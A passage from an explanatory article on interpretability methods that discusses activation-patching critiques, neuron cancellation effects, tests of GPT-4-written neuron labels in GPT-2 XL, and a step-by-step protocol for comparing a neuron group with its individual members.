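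Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and in a second experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. The second objection, overfitting, doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing. The reply is convincing about the disconnected part, but it gives less reason to reject the comparison with patching the whole layer.

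For groups of neurons, cancellation is a more relevant version of the problem. Makelov and colleagues note that the effect they found can also be described as two directions that normally cancel each other out, with the patch changing only one of them. The same can happen with whole neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the margin and ten others each subtract 1. Together the twenty contribute nothing, but a ranking that selects neurons supporting the answer will pick the first ten, and ablating them will lower the margin by 10. The model does depend on these ten neurons, but only because the others oppose them. The "an" community may have such opponents. Ablating a group together with its strongest opponents, or ablating the whole layer, would reveal the cancellation.

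### Whether the label is right

A group can have a real effect even if its label is wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored highest in the original study. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and only 50% of the examples it fired on fitted the description. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

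They also tested whether groups of neurons with similar descriptions matched those descriptions better. For each group, they trained a probe on the neurons' activations to predict whether a text fitted the description. The table shows the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Neurons in the group | Chosen by description | Chosen at random |
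|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Larger groups scored higher, but random groups improved faster, so the difference between the chosen and random groups fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Without the comparison to random groups, the 16 neurons would have seemed to represent the concept better than one neuron does. Much of the improvement probably came from giving the probe more activations.

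Huang and colleagues then tested causal effects by patching. For example, if a group represents years, copying its activations from a prompt about the year 2000 into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, groups chosen by their descriptions did no better than random groups of the same size. Groups chosen because they were more active on the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure, which is over a thousand neurons, accounted for about 80% of the layer's effect.

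These results concern one set of descriptions for a 2019 model, and labels in newer work have sometimes predicted causal effects. For example, zeroing ADAG's "Capital city first token" cluster made the model name a state instead of its capital. A label can also be too narrow, as "month neurons" would be for the 28 addition neurons Feucht and colleagues found. A good test of a label therefore includes prompts for which a broader or competing label predicts a different result.

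### A protocol for comparing a group with its members

1. Write down the claim, the replacement method and the measure of the effect before running the test. Use the margin to compare joint and separate effects, and KL divergence to detect other changes.
2. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set with different wording. Choose the group, its size and its best single member using only the selection set.
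3. On the test set, ablate each member alone, the whole group, and the group without each member in turn. With the intact run, this takes 2n + 2 runs per prompt for n neurons, or 26 for a group of 12. Test every subset if the group is small enough.
4. Compare the group with at least 99 random groups matched for size, layers and activation strength, and compare its best member with matched single neurons. Add groups that the same method selects for other concepts.
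5. Repeat the ablations with activations from other inputs in which the concept varies, and ablate the group together with its strongest opponents.
6. Scale the group's activations until its target effect equals that of the best single member, then compare the side effects on related concepts and ordinary text.
7. Repeat the selection with another method and other prompts, and report how much the groups overlap. If different groups work equally well, describe each as sufficient rather than as the mechanism.
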